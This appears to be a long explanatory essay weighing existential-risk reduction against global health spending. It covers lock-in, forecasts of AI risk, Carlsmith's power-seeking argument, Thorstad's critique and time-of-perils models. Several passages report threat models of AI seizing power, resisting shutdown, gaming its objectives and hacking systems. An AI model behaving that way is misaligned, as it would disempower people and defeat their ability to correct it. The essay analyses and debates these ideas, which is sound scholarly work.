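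Another reader objects that maxipok is a heuristic, so we should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. That is fair to Bostrom, and one hypothetical world government doesn't refute a rule of thumb. But the objection doesn't defend the stronger claim that MacAskill and Assadi dispute, which is that in the highest-stakes decisions, the best options overall are always close to the best for reducing existential risk.

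### How a choice could last

Maxipok might be right for a different reason if the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually disappear. Empires fall and ideologies fade, so an improvement to the world's institutions might make no difference a million years from now.

MacAskill and Assadi think this century could be different because of lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. One route is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. A government could instruct an AGI to enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its goals against those of earlier versions. The other route is the settlement of space. If the distances between stars make a settled star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker, whoever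 arrives first might keep it indefinitely.

Temporary events could contribute to both. A dictator secure for only ten years might use them to gain another twenty, and then obtain AGI before those ran out. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement about technology that doesn't yet exist, and it is open to doubt. Backups protect the wording of an AI's goals better than their interpretation. A reader of *Against Maxipok* suggests that an AI that kept learning might come to understand its concepts differently, which would change its goals in effect even if the wording stayed the same.

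Even if the effects of everything short of extinction fade over time, it doesn't follow that we should adopt maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The right rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI that killed every human and carried on by itself would count as such a civilisation, so this rule would give us no reason to make AI safe.

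### Is the future good on balance?

If we expect the future to be bad, a higher chance of survival makes things worse. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should expect it to be good. Our descendants will probably know more than we do and have longer to reflect, so we would probably endorse much of what they choose. They will also have the technology to achieve it. In one estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims that we would share after reflection as to opposing aims.

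They also argue that people who expect a human future to contain more bad than good still have reason to prevent extinction. Humans might relieve the suffering of wild animals, or of creatures on other planets, and if we died out, another species might settle space and treat its inhabitants worse than we would. Work against extinction also often makes smaller disasters less likely and encourages countries to cooperate.

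Some critics reject the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. With that assumption, the total view leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion: a world where everyone is very happy is worse than some world where even more people are in torment, provided the second world also contains enough other people whose lives are barely worth living. Those who find this unacceptable may decide that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. On that view, a future that is wonderful for nearly everyone is still bad if it contains enough torture, unless the absence of that future would lead to something worse.

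Other replies dispute the forecast. A person in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering that humans cause would not have foreseen factory farming, and conscious computer programs may be even harder for people to sympathise with than chickens. Suffering is also simple to produce, whereas a good life may need several things to go right at once. Lowering only the assumed ratio, from 40 to 10, reverses Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion that our descendants would relieve more suffering than they caused.

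The argument about other species also needs strong assumptions. Suppose others would settle the same region of space with probability p if we died out, and would make it x times as bad as we would. Human survival is the lesser evil only if p × x is greater than 1. If p is 10 per cent, the others would have to make the region more than ten times as bad as we would, and nobody has any evidence about how aliens would behave.

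A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that there could be vast numbers of miserable lives, because people who preferred death could end their lives. That may be true of free adults in a rich society, but farm animals have no such choice, and neither would a digital mind whose owner controlled its software.

The possibility that future lives would be bad can reverse the $100 million comparison. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, and that they would be either all good or all equally bad. If the chance that they would be good is 60 per cent, their expected value is 0.6 × 10¹⁶ minus 0.4 × 10¹⁶, or 2 × 10¹⁵ good lives. The programme is then worth two billion lives, 100,000 times as many as the nets save. If the chance is exactly 50 per cent, the future lives cancel out and only the eight billion people now alive count. The programme is then worth 8,000 lives, fewer than the nets save. It is worth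 more than the nets if the chance is above 50.00006 per cent, and does more harm than good if the chance is below 49.99996 per cent.

Nobody can estimate the goodness of the distant future to five decimal places. By this arithmetic, anyone even slightly optimistic should choose the programme, but it is hard to say what would justify that optimism. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) similarly finds that strong ignorance about the future's net value makes existential risk reduction less cost-effective than certain global health charities. One reason to prioritise survival anyway is that better-informed people could decide later whether to spread into space, though lock-in might remove that choice before they were ready to make it.

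Pilz, Bergman and colleagues explain in *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* why the expected value of reducing extinction risk could be negative. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) observes that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, which matters especially to people who are averse to risk. None of this makes causing extinction a sensible aim. Even people who expect the future to be bad have strong reasons against violence, including uncertainty about ethics and the value of cooperating with those who disagree. They have reason to work on improving the future instead of changing the probability that humanity survives.

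### What this means for work on AI

If Dichotomy is true and the good cluster is likely to be good, preventing an AI takeover is the top priority. A takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI kept some humans alive, as we have done with giant pandas, but used everything else for something worthless. In the Discussion Thread, one participant classed most work on AI risk as improving the future, because an AI that replaced us would still be intelligent life from Earth. MacAskill's model puts the same work under S, so people can agree about what to do but disagree about whether to call it survival.

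If futures in which humanity survives vary widely in value, preventing a few people from using AI to seize power deserves similar attention. Measures that stop AI itself from taking over could make this problem worse, since a dictator would want an AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people. He also prioritises decisions about the rights of digital beings and the governance of space. MacAskill and Assadi would favour international agreements that give people more time before AGI arrives, and clauses that require later generations to reauthorise major treaties.

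For those who give most weight to suffering, the urgent work is preventing AI from creating misery on a large scale, through mistreated digital minds or conflict between powerful systems. Preventing AI takeover helps only if the people who stay in control would cause less suffering than the AI, and they might not. Limits on concentrated power look more promising, because a cruel or indifferent ruler with permanent control is one of the more likely causes of suffering on that scale.

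## Estimating the risk from each technology and how far effort can lower it

The value of humanity's survival is roughly the same whichever technology threatens it. A consequentialist choosing between work on AI and work on nuclear weapons therefore has to compare Δp, the reduction in risk that the same money would buy. Δp equals the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the money would remove. Many people have estimated the size, but the few who have estimated the share have mostly had to guess.

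### A ranking of dangers

Ord's *The Precipice* gives the best-known ranking, based on his personal estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the hundred years after 2020. He used "unaligned" AI to mean AI whose aims conflict with ours.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
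| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

If a dollar removed the same share of each risk, spending to reduce the risk from AI would do a hundred times as much good as spending to reduce the risk from nuclear war, so nuclear work would do more good only if a dollar removed more than a hundred times as large a share. Climate change could kill millions of people and still rank low in this table, because Ord was estimating only the chance that it would end or permanently ruin humanity's future.

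*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are meant to "show the right order of magnitude". The factor of three between AI and engineered pandemics therefore means little. The estimate for AI is 100 times the estimate for nuclear war, so it would still be larger if one of the two were wrong by a factor of ten. The figures also cover more than extinction, though the online abstract of Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, presents the total as a one-in-six chance that humans die out. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that AI and engineered pandemics, which make up most of Ord's total, are much less dangerous than he believes.

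In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Their medians for a catastrophe were 20 per cent and 9 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, as Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

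The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Both groups ranked AI as the greatest risk, but the experts put engineered pathogens second, at 1 per cent, while the superforecasters put nuclear weapons second, at about 0.07 per cent. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and hardly changed their estimates. It isn't clear which group to trust, since the experts knew more about the dangers, and the superforecasters had proved their skill at forecasting, but only on questions that were soon settled.

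### Newer forecasts for AI

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered the same question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

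The median of 10 per cent covers outcomes in which AI leaves people alive but powerless, as well as extinction. Someone who thinks the first is much more likely could answer 10 per cent while putting extinction at 1 per cent. The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied, of whom 1,580 entered the analysis. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. People who choose to take part can also differ greatly from those who don't. For example, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50 per cent to a very similar question before the event began.

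The same survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Respondents gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098, though the two events sound almost the same. If researchers are this inconsistent about the technology they work on, their probabilities for its most extreme effects are unlikely to be precise.

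*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert also attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow.

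Such a catastrophe could leave nearly nine-tenths of humanity alive, so the risk of extinction must be lower. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was 30 per cent of their estimate of catastrophe risk, and the superforecasters' was 11 per cent of theirs. Applying those ratios to the panel's 10 per cent suggests an extinction risk of roughly 3 per cent or 1 per cent. The conversion is crude because the ratios cover dangers of every kind.

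*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, the same as the researchers', and nine-tenths of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models learned from human writing, probably including earlier surveys, so the match adds very little independent evidence.

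### Probabilities without frequencies

We can use our species' survival to estimate the extinction risk from natural disasters. Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly much smaller. Even this record needs careful interpretation, because nobody would be alive to study a history that had ended in extinction. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, so their record is much weaker evidence, and we have no record for AI that could overpower humanity.

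We also can't check forecasts of extinction afterwards. If a forecaster gives extinction a 10 per cent chance, our survival wouldn't show that she was wrong, and if we went extinct, nobody would be left to check. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it", though he thinks a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not unreasonable.

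In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, objects that claims of this kind are not scientific unless someone could prove them wrong. Her objection applies more to the final probability of extinction than to the steps behind it. One step in many stories is that AI could create a virus that kills everyone. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that having all the pieces of a virus doesn't mean they will fit together, and that drug design would be very easy if they did. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Experiments can provide some evidence about both claims, though they can't produce a probability of extinction.

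In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disputes by using language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then comparing optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causal claims, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, but the finding suggests that better evidence could narrow some of the gap between estimates.

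### When the calculation itself is wrong

Sometimes scientists do produce a precise and reassuring probability. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as violent for billions of years, and that the Earth and the stars were still there. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that any probability from such an argument holds only if the argument is sound. The full probability of disaster is

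P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss rises from eight deaths to about 8,000.

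Competent physicists make such mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Checking an argument that a collider is safe by a separate method helps, since two independent arguments are unlikely to both be wrong.

The same reasoning can lower a high estimate. Suppose an argument for danger from AI implies a 10 per cent risk but has a one-in-five chance of being sound, and the risk is 0.1 per cent if it is unsound. The combined risk is 0.2 × 10 per cent plus 0.8 × 0.1 per cent, or about 2.1 per cent. Allowing for possible errors tends to raise very small estimates and lower very large ones, so it is a poor reason for ignoring a danger that experts put at several per cent.

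### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price thinks many public dismissals of AI risk ignore a basic rule of safety. Price (2024) states the rule in *Big bang, low bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a crew of seven is an expected loss of 0.07 lives. A one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of losing eight billion people carries about the same expected loss.

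Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather had damaged its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was closer to one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial flying as a very rough standard. It has about one serious accident in every ten million flights. The AI researchers' median estimate of 10 per cent is a million times higher than that rate.

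Some critics call such probabilities guesses. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements because carrying on as before is also a choice with its own risks. This is a good reason to use an estimate when there is nothing better, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. The *Challenger* engineers had worked on the seals and described the failure six months in advance. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a future AI system, and Price concedes that the experts are less directly connected to the technology in this case.

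Another objection is that the rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That is a fair defence of taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't apply to a single grant, which might change the risk by only one in a million, and such small probabilities cause further difficulties for decision theory. Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed fears of AI doomsday, and his rule is more useful for answering such dismissals than for dividing a budget. A government could use it to justify investigating a danger, but not to estimate how much another $100 million would reduce that danger.

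### Doubts about a leading argument

Many estimates of the risk from AI rest on the idea that powerful systems will seek power. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke this argument into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
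| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power over people in damaging ways | 65% |
| They end up disempowering all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, which supports the third and fourth steps. The thesis holds that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob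 a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Defenders of the thesis reply that AI developers may fail to instil any such scruples. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Real systems have made smaller mistakes of this kind. One system trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys, and ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up its research, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and what a model says may not match what it does during a long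 task. Scripps News reports that AI systems have since hacked into other computer systems, though this falls far short of taking over the world.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent that is shut down stays in a single state forever, while one that stays on can reach many states. For most ways of assigning values to those states, the best plan keeps options open and so avoids shutdown. Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go there and stay, so Dreamland would solve the problem. If a clever agent would instead see that all those states are really alike and ignore their number, then counting states doesn't show that agents will resist shutdown either. Thorstad adds that training selects an agent's values,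 so they aren't a random draw from all possible values. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and the number of other crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

Thorstad concludes that if a leading argument for existential risk from AI is weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. He also thinks that unprecedented concern about AI calls for an equally strong argument. Price, by contrast, thinks that the people who want to set the danger aside need the stronger case. For someone who maximises expected value, neither side has a special burden of proof. Thorstad has shown that certain arguments don't establish their conclusion, which is a reason to lower the estimated probability of existential catastrophe from AI, but not to zero.

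If we lower Carlsmith's third and fourth probabilities to 10 per cent each, a large concession to Thorstad, the product falls from about 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. That is still twice the 0.1 per cent from which Greaves and MacAskill derive a one-in-a-million reduction for $100 million. Doubts of this size therefore do not make the nets the better choice. Whether the money would reduce the risk is a more serious uncertainty.

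### Whether effort makes a difference

Yampolskiy, the pessimist among the podcast guests, compares controlling superintelligent AI permanently to building a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, research on control can't make us permanently safe, and the money for it might do more good in a campaign against building such AI. LeCun expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the danger manageable. If LeCun is right, extra donations add little because companies will fix most problems anyway. A donation is most likely to matter if the danger is real and solvable and too few people are working on it.

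Effective altruists often express this thought as a product of three ratios, which they call scale, tractability and neglectedness:

The good done per extra dollar is the product of three factors: (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars).

The middle quantities cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction and the world spends $1 billion a year to reduce it. Another $100 million is a 10 per cent increase. If that increase solves one ten-thousandth of the problem, it lowers the risk by 1 per cent × 1/10,000, or one in a million. If the world spends $10 billion, the same $100 million is only a 1 per cent increase, and with the same tractability it lowers the risk by one in ten million.

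The formula is a reminder to ask how much others already spend, but it can't be used to calculate what share of the problem extra money would solve. A problem may also be neglected because nobody can see how to make progress on it.

Experts expect some safety measures to work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, consulted in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things carried on as usual, but only five if practical safety measures were in place. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far from extinction. These counts also don't show how far each probability fell, and they are based on experts' predictions rather than tests of the measures.

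### Published estimates of cost-effectiveness

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, collected proposed standards for deciding whether work on existential risk is worth funding. The median standard was a reduction in risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. For $100 million, that comes to about one in 46,000, or 22 times the reduction in the $100 million comparison. This is a target for grants rather than a measured result. As far as Grilo knows, people have always guessed such reductions directly.

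For engineered pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill draw on work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed in 2017 that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove at least 1 per cent of the extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill put that risk at one in 22,000 this century, so $250 billion would lower it by one in 2.2 million, and a proportional share for $100 million is about one in 5.5 billion. With Ord's estimate of one in 30 for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, the same calculation gives about one in 7.5 million for $100 million. The two results differ by a factor of more than 700, and both depend on the 1 per cent figure, which is an assumption.

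The highest of these estimates of the effect of $100 million is about 120,000 times the lowest. GiveWell's estimate for its largest grant for nets has only a roughly fourfold spread. The two spreads aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers different programmes and the second a single grant, but the evidence for nets is clearly much better.

### When safety work adds to the danger

A safety programme can also make extinction more likely. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, partly with safety in mind, developed a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies later used the method to turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which brought in more money and competition. Someone else might have invented it soon afterwards, and it also made the models less likely to give harmful answers, so we can't be sure it increased the danger overall.

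Safety-minded companies raise the same problem. International Business Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are racing to build the technology first. His account supports the fear that a company founded to make AI safer can end up speeding up its development. A defender of Anthropic could reply that the race would continue without it, led by less careful people. Biologists have a similar dispute about experiments that make viruses more contagious to prepare for a pandemic, since an accident or a published method could cause one.

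A programme can cancel its own benefit by making rapid progress even slightly more likely. The forecasting panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. Suppose that the corresponding gap for extinction is only one percentage point, and that rapid progress causes it. A programme that raised the probability of rapid progress by one in 10,000 would then add one in a million to the risk of extinction, which is as much as the programme in the $100 million comparison removes.

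### A smaller or negative reduction

We now repeat the $100 million comparison with assumptions less favourable to the programme. The nets still save 20,000 people. The table shows the expected number of lives the programme saves if we count only the eight billion people alive now, and if we use two of the earlier estimates of the number of possible future lives. Here and below, we assume those future lives are good.

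| Effect on extinction risk | Present people only | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by one in a million | 8,000 | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Falls by one in a billion | 8 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Falls by one in 5.5 billion | 1 | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| Rises by one in a billion | −8 | −100,000 | −10 million |

With a reduction of one in a billion, the programme saves more people than the nets only if survival would secure more than 20 trillion lives, instead of 20 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, it saves five times as many people as the nets. With their lower figure for biosecurity, the nets save slightly more.

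If the programme raises the risk, it does more harm the longer the future would otherwise last. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, an increase of one in a billion means ten million fewer expected lives. The foundation might not know whether its programme raises or lowers the risk. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then one in five million, which saves two billion expected lives out of the same 10¹⁶. If the chances are even, the programme has no expected benefit and the nets are better.

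The foundation could respond by choosing work that is unlikely to backfire. Masks, ventilation and early detection of outbreaks protect people without helping anyone build a weapon, whereas research on making viruses more contagious might protect people but also help someone build one. The choice is harder for AI, because a method that makes a system more reliable usually also makes it more useful.

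## How long the benefit of surviving this century lasts

Preventing extinction this century allows people to live in later centuries only if nothing else ends humanity soon afterwards. The value of survival, V, therefore depends on how the risk of extinction changes over time as well as on how many people could live.

### The same risk in every century

The simple model in *High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century's value counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

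v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 per cent this is 4v, and with a risk of 0.1 per cent it is 999v.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later centuries. The risk falls by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

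f × r × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent: half a century of human life. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one century. Harris explains in *Summary* that when the risk is high, the future is probably short, so there is less to save, and when the risk is low, halving it only slightly raises the chance of survival.

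If the programme instead lowers the risk by a fixed absolute amount, Δp, its value is

Δp × v/r.

Thorstad also uses f for this amount, so he writes the result as fv/r. This is the product Δp × V from the first section, with V equal to v/r. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk in every century would otherwise be 20 per cent, and 0.5v if it would be 2 per cent.

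Which formula applies depends on how spending reduces the risk. If $100 million removes a fixed share of the risk, the programme is equally valuable whether the risk is high or low. If it removes a fixed amount, the programme is less valuable when the risk is higher. So a high risk that lasts for many centuries does not strengthen the case for spending on surviving this one, and may weaken it, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

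### When later centuries are better or safer

Thorstad then considers more generous assumptions, under which future centuries contain more people with longer and better lives. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, and if it grows quadratically, a hundred times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r with linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut, such as from 20 per cent to 18 per cent.

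| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5,000,000v |

Growth increases the value of prevention in every row, but much less when the risk is high, because humanity will then probably not reach the centuries that hold most of the value. With quadratic growth, the cut is worth about 11,000 times as much when the risk is 0.2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent.

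The answer could be different if value grew very quickly and then levelled off. A reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's online version of the argument, points out that humanity uses a tiny share of the sun's energy, so a future century might be worth more than a billion times as much as ours. If value grew that much within a few centuries, survival would be enormously valuable even with a constant risk of 20 per cent. Thorstad replied that he had not modelled this kind of growth.

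A programme might also protect later centuries. If it cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century forever, it is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

With a risk of 20 per cent, a permanent cut of 10 per cent in that risk is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of 90 per cent is worth 45 centuries. These benefits are large, but modest for a programme that has to keep working for as long as humanity exists. Only removing all risk forever would have unlimited value in this model, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

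### The time of perils

Ord's estimate of one in six is for a single century, and few people who worry about this century expect the danger to stay at the same level forever. Many accept the time of perils hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The idea comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets invent the means to destroy themselves, and that some learn to control them while others die out.

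To model this, suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and lower afterwards. Let V_safe be the value of the future once the dangerous period has ended. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth at most fv for the benefits during the perilous centuries, plus

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

Here f × r is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries. The next table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk when the risk during the perilous period is 20 per cent a century.

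| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The benefit of surviving this century is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to give up a lot to stay alive. The other faces it for a year. She will almost certainly die whatever she does today, so she has more reason to enjoy the time she has.

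### Why the danger might pass

Ord suggests that humanity could become wiser as it matures, developing virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad doubts that this would reduce the risk enough. He argues that if a government representing 5 per cent of the world's people came to care equally about everyone, prevention would become at most 20 times as important to it, because it would have 20 times as many people to protect. This may underestimate the effect of unity, because a united world might also avoid wars and arms races, which are dangerous in themselves. On patience, Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies or official guardians could give future people more of a voice, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

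Economic growth might also lead to safety. Some economists think that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer, in a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that extinction risk could follow the same pattern. In his model the risk is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is consumption, H is the output of the part of the economy that works on safety, and the other letters are constants. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers and research into safety. If safety work is effective enough, the risk then falls exponentially towards zero.

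Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has several doubts about it. Consumption drives climate change, but the most feared risks, those from AI and engineered viruses, depend on advances in technology. New safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. And the model assumes that a society divides its resources in the best way, whereas in practice each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety.

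A third hope is that humanity will settle other planets. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. Independence is plausible for asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars, and people might carry a virus there. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, but humanity will need thousands of years to build them, and the model requires humanity to become safe soon.

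The most important possibility today is that advanced AI with good aims will protect us. A system that outperformed people at every kind of research could detect outbreaks, stop anyone from building dangerous weapons, and keep doing so for millions of years. AI, the largest danger in Ord's ranking, would then also be the best reason to think that high extinction risk is temporary. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote as too complicated for one paper. That leaves a large gap, because many people who prioritize AI risk expect AI to make us safe.

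The time of perils hypothesis may also need less special support than it seems to. Another reader of the online version points out that humanity's long survival rules out a constantly high risk in the past. If the risk is high now, it has risen recently, and this reader sees no strong reason to assume that it will stay high rather than fall again. Others answered that the risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, or drift without any pattern, so one short period of danger is only one of many possibilities. This exchange makes it hard to dismiss the hypothesis as extremely improbable, but gives no reason to call it likely.

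### Three mistakes in published estimates

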